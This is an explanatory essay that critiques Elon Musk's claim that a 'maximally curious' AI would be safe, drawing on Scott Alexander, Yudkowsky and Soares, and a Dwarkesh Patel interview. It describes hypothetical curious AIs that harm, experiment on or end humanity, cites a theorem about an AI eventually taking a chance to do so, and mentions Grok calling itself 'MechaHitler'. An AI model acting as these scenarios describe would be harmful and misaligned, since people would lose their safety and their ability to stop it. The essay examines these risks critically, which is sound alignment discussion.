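Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has argued that curiosity could be a safeguard. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson in Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because "we are an interesting part of the universe". That July, Fortune (2023) reported his view that a "maximally curious, maximally truthful" AI was probably the safest kind, since humanity was more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together.

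The argument assumes that developers can make curiosity an AI's ruling motive. Scott Alexander disputes this in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Suppose a company rewards an AI for acting curious, and the AI searches for lost cities and surveys distant moons. It might actually want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if there were no atoms there. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise argue that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to their 2025 book. They point to xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. That episode involved a chatbot's instructions rather than a reward for curiosity, but it shows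 a developer failing to get the truth-seeker it asked for.

Even a developer with perfect control over an AI's motives would have to choose a kind of curiosity, and the choice affects whether the AI would find people interesting. An AI rewarded for prediction error could prefer watching static to watching people. One rewarded for learning progress would study people until it stopped improving and then turn to something else. One rewarded for empowerment would value people mainly as something to control. Any of these AIs would compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same matter, not just with rocks, as Musk does.

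In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk why an AI wouldn't find its own creations more interesting than people. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity. He argued that by eliminating humanity, the AI would gain only a tiny number of extra robots and lose the chance to see how humanity develops. This is a fair point about an AI with vast resources, which would need only a small share of them to keep people alive. But the argument only supports keeping some people, or detailed records of them, and doesn't give the AI a reason to let people run their own lives.

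The least convincing step is from finding people interesting to treating them well. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. An AI that wanted to know what causes human happiness could learn only so much by watching, so it would have good reason to intervene. Alexander suggests it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Yudkowsky and Soares add that happy, healthy, free people aren't an efficient way to produce truths. When Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand, Musk replied that humans have set aside protected areas for them. But the people who created those areas cared about chimpanzees, and curiosity alone doesn't lead to that concern.

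If "maximally curious" means exploring enough to do well in every computable world, Cohen and colleagues' theorem also applies. Under its assumptions, an AI that kept getting chances to end humanity would eventually take one, unless it lost the ability first.

Musk told Patel that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties, and that it was better to try than not to. He also said people couldn't expect to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. Given the same uncertainty, Alexander instead favors an AI that follows orders, because its developers can tell it to be as curious as possible and tell it to stop if it starts to hurt people. They may not get a second chance if they make curiosity its main goal from the start.
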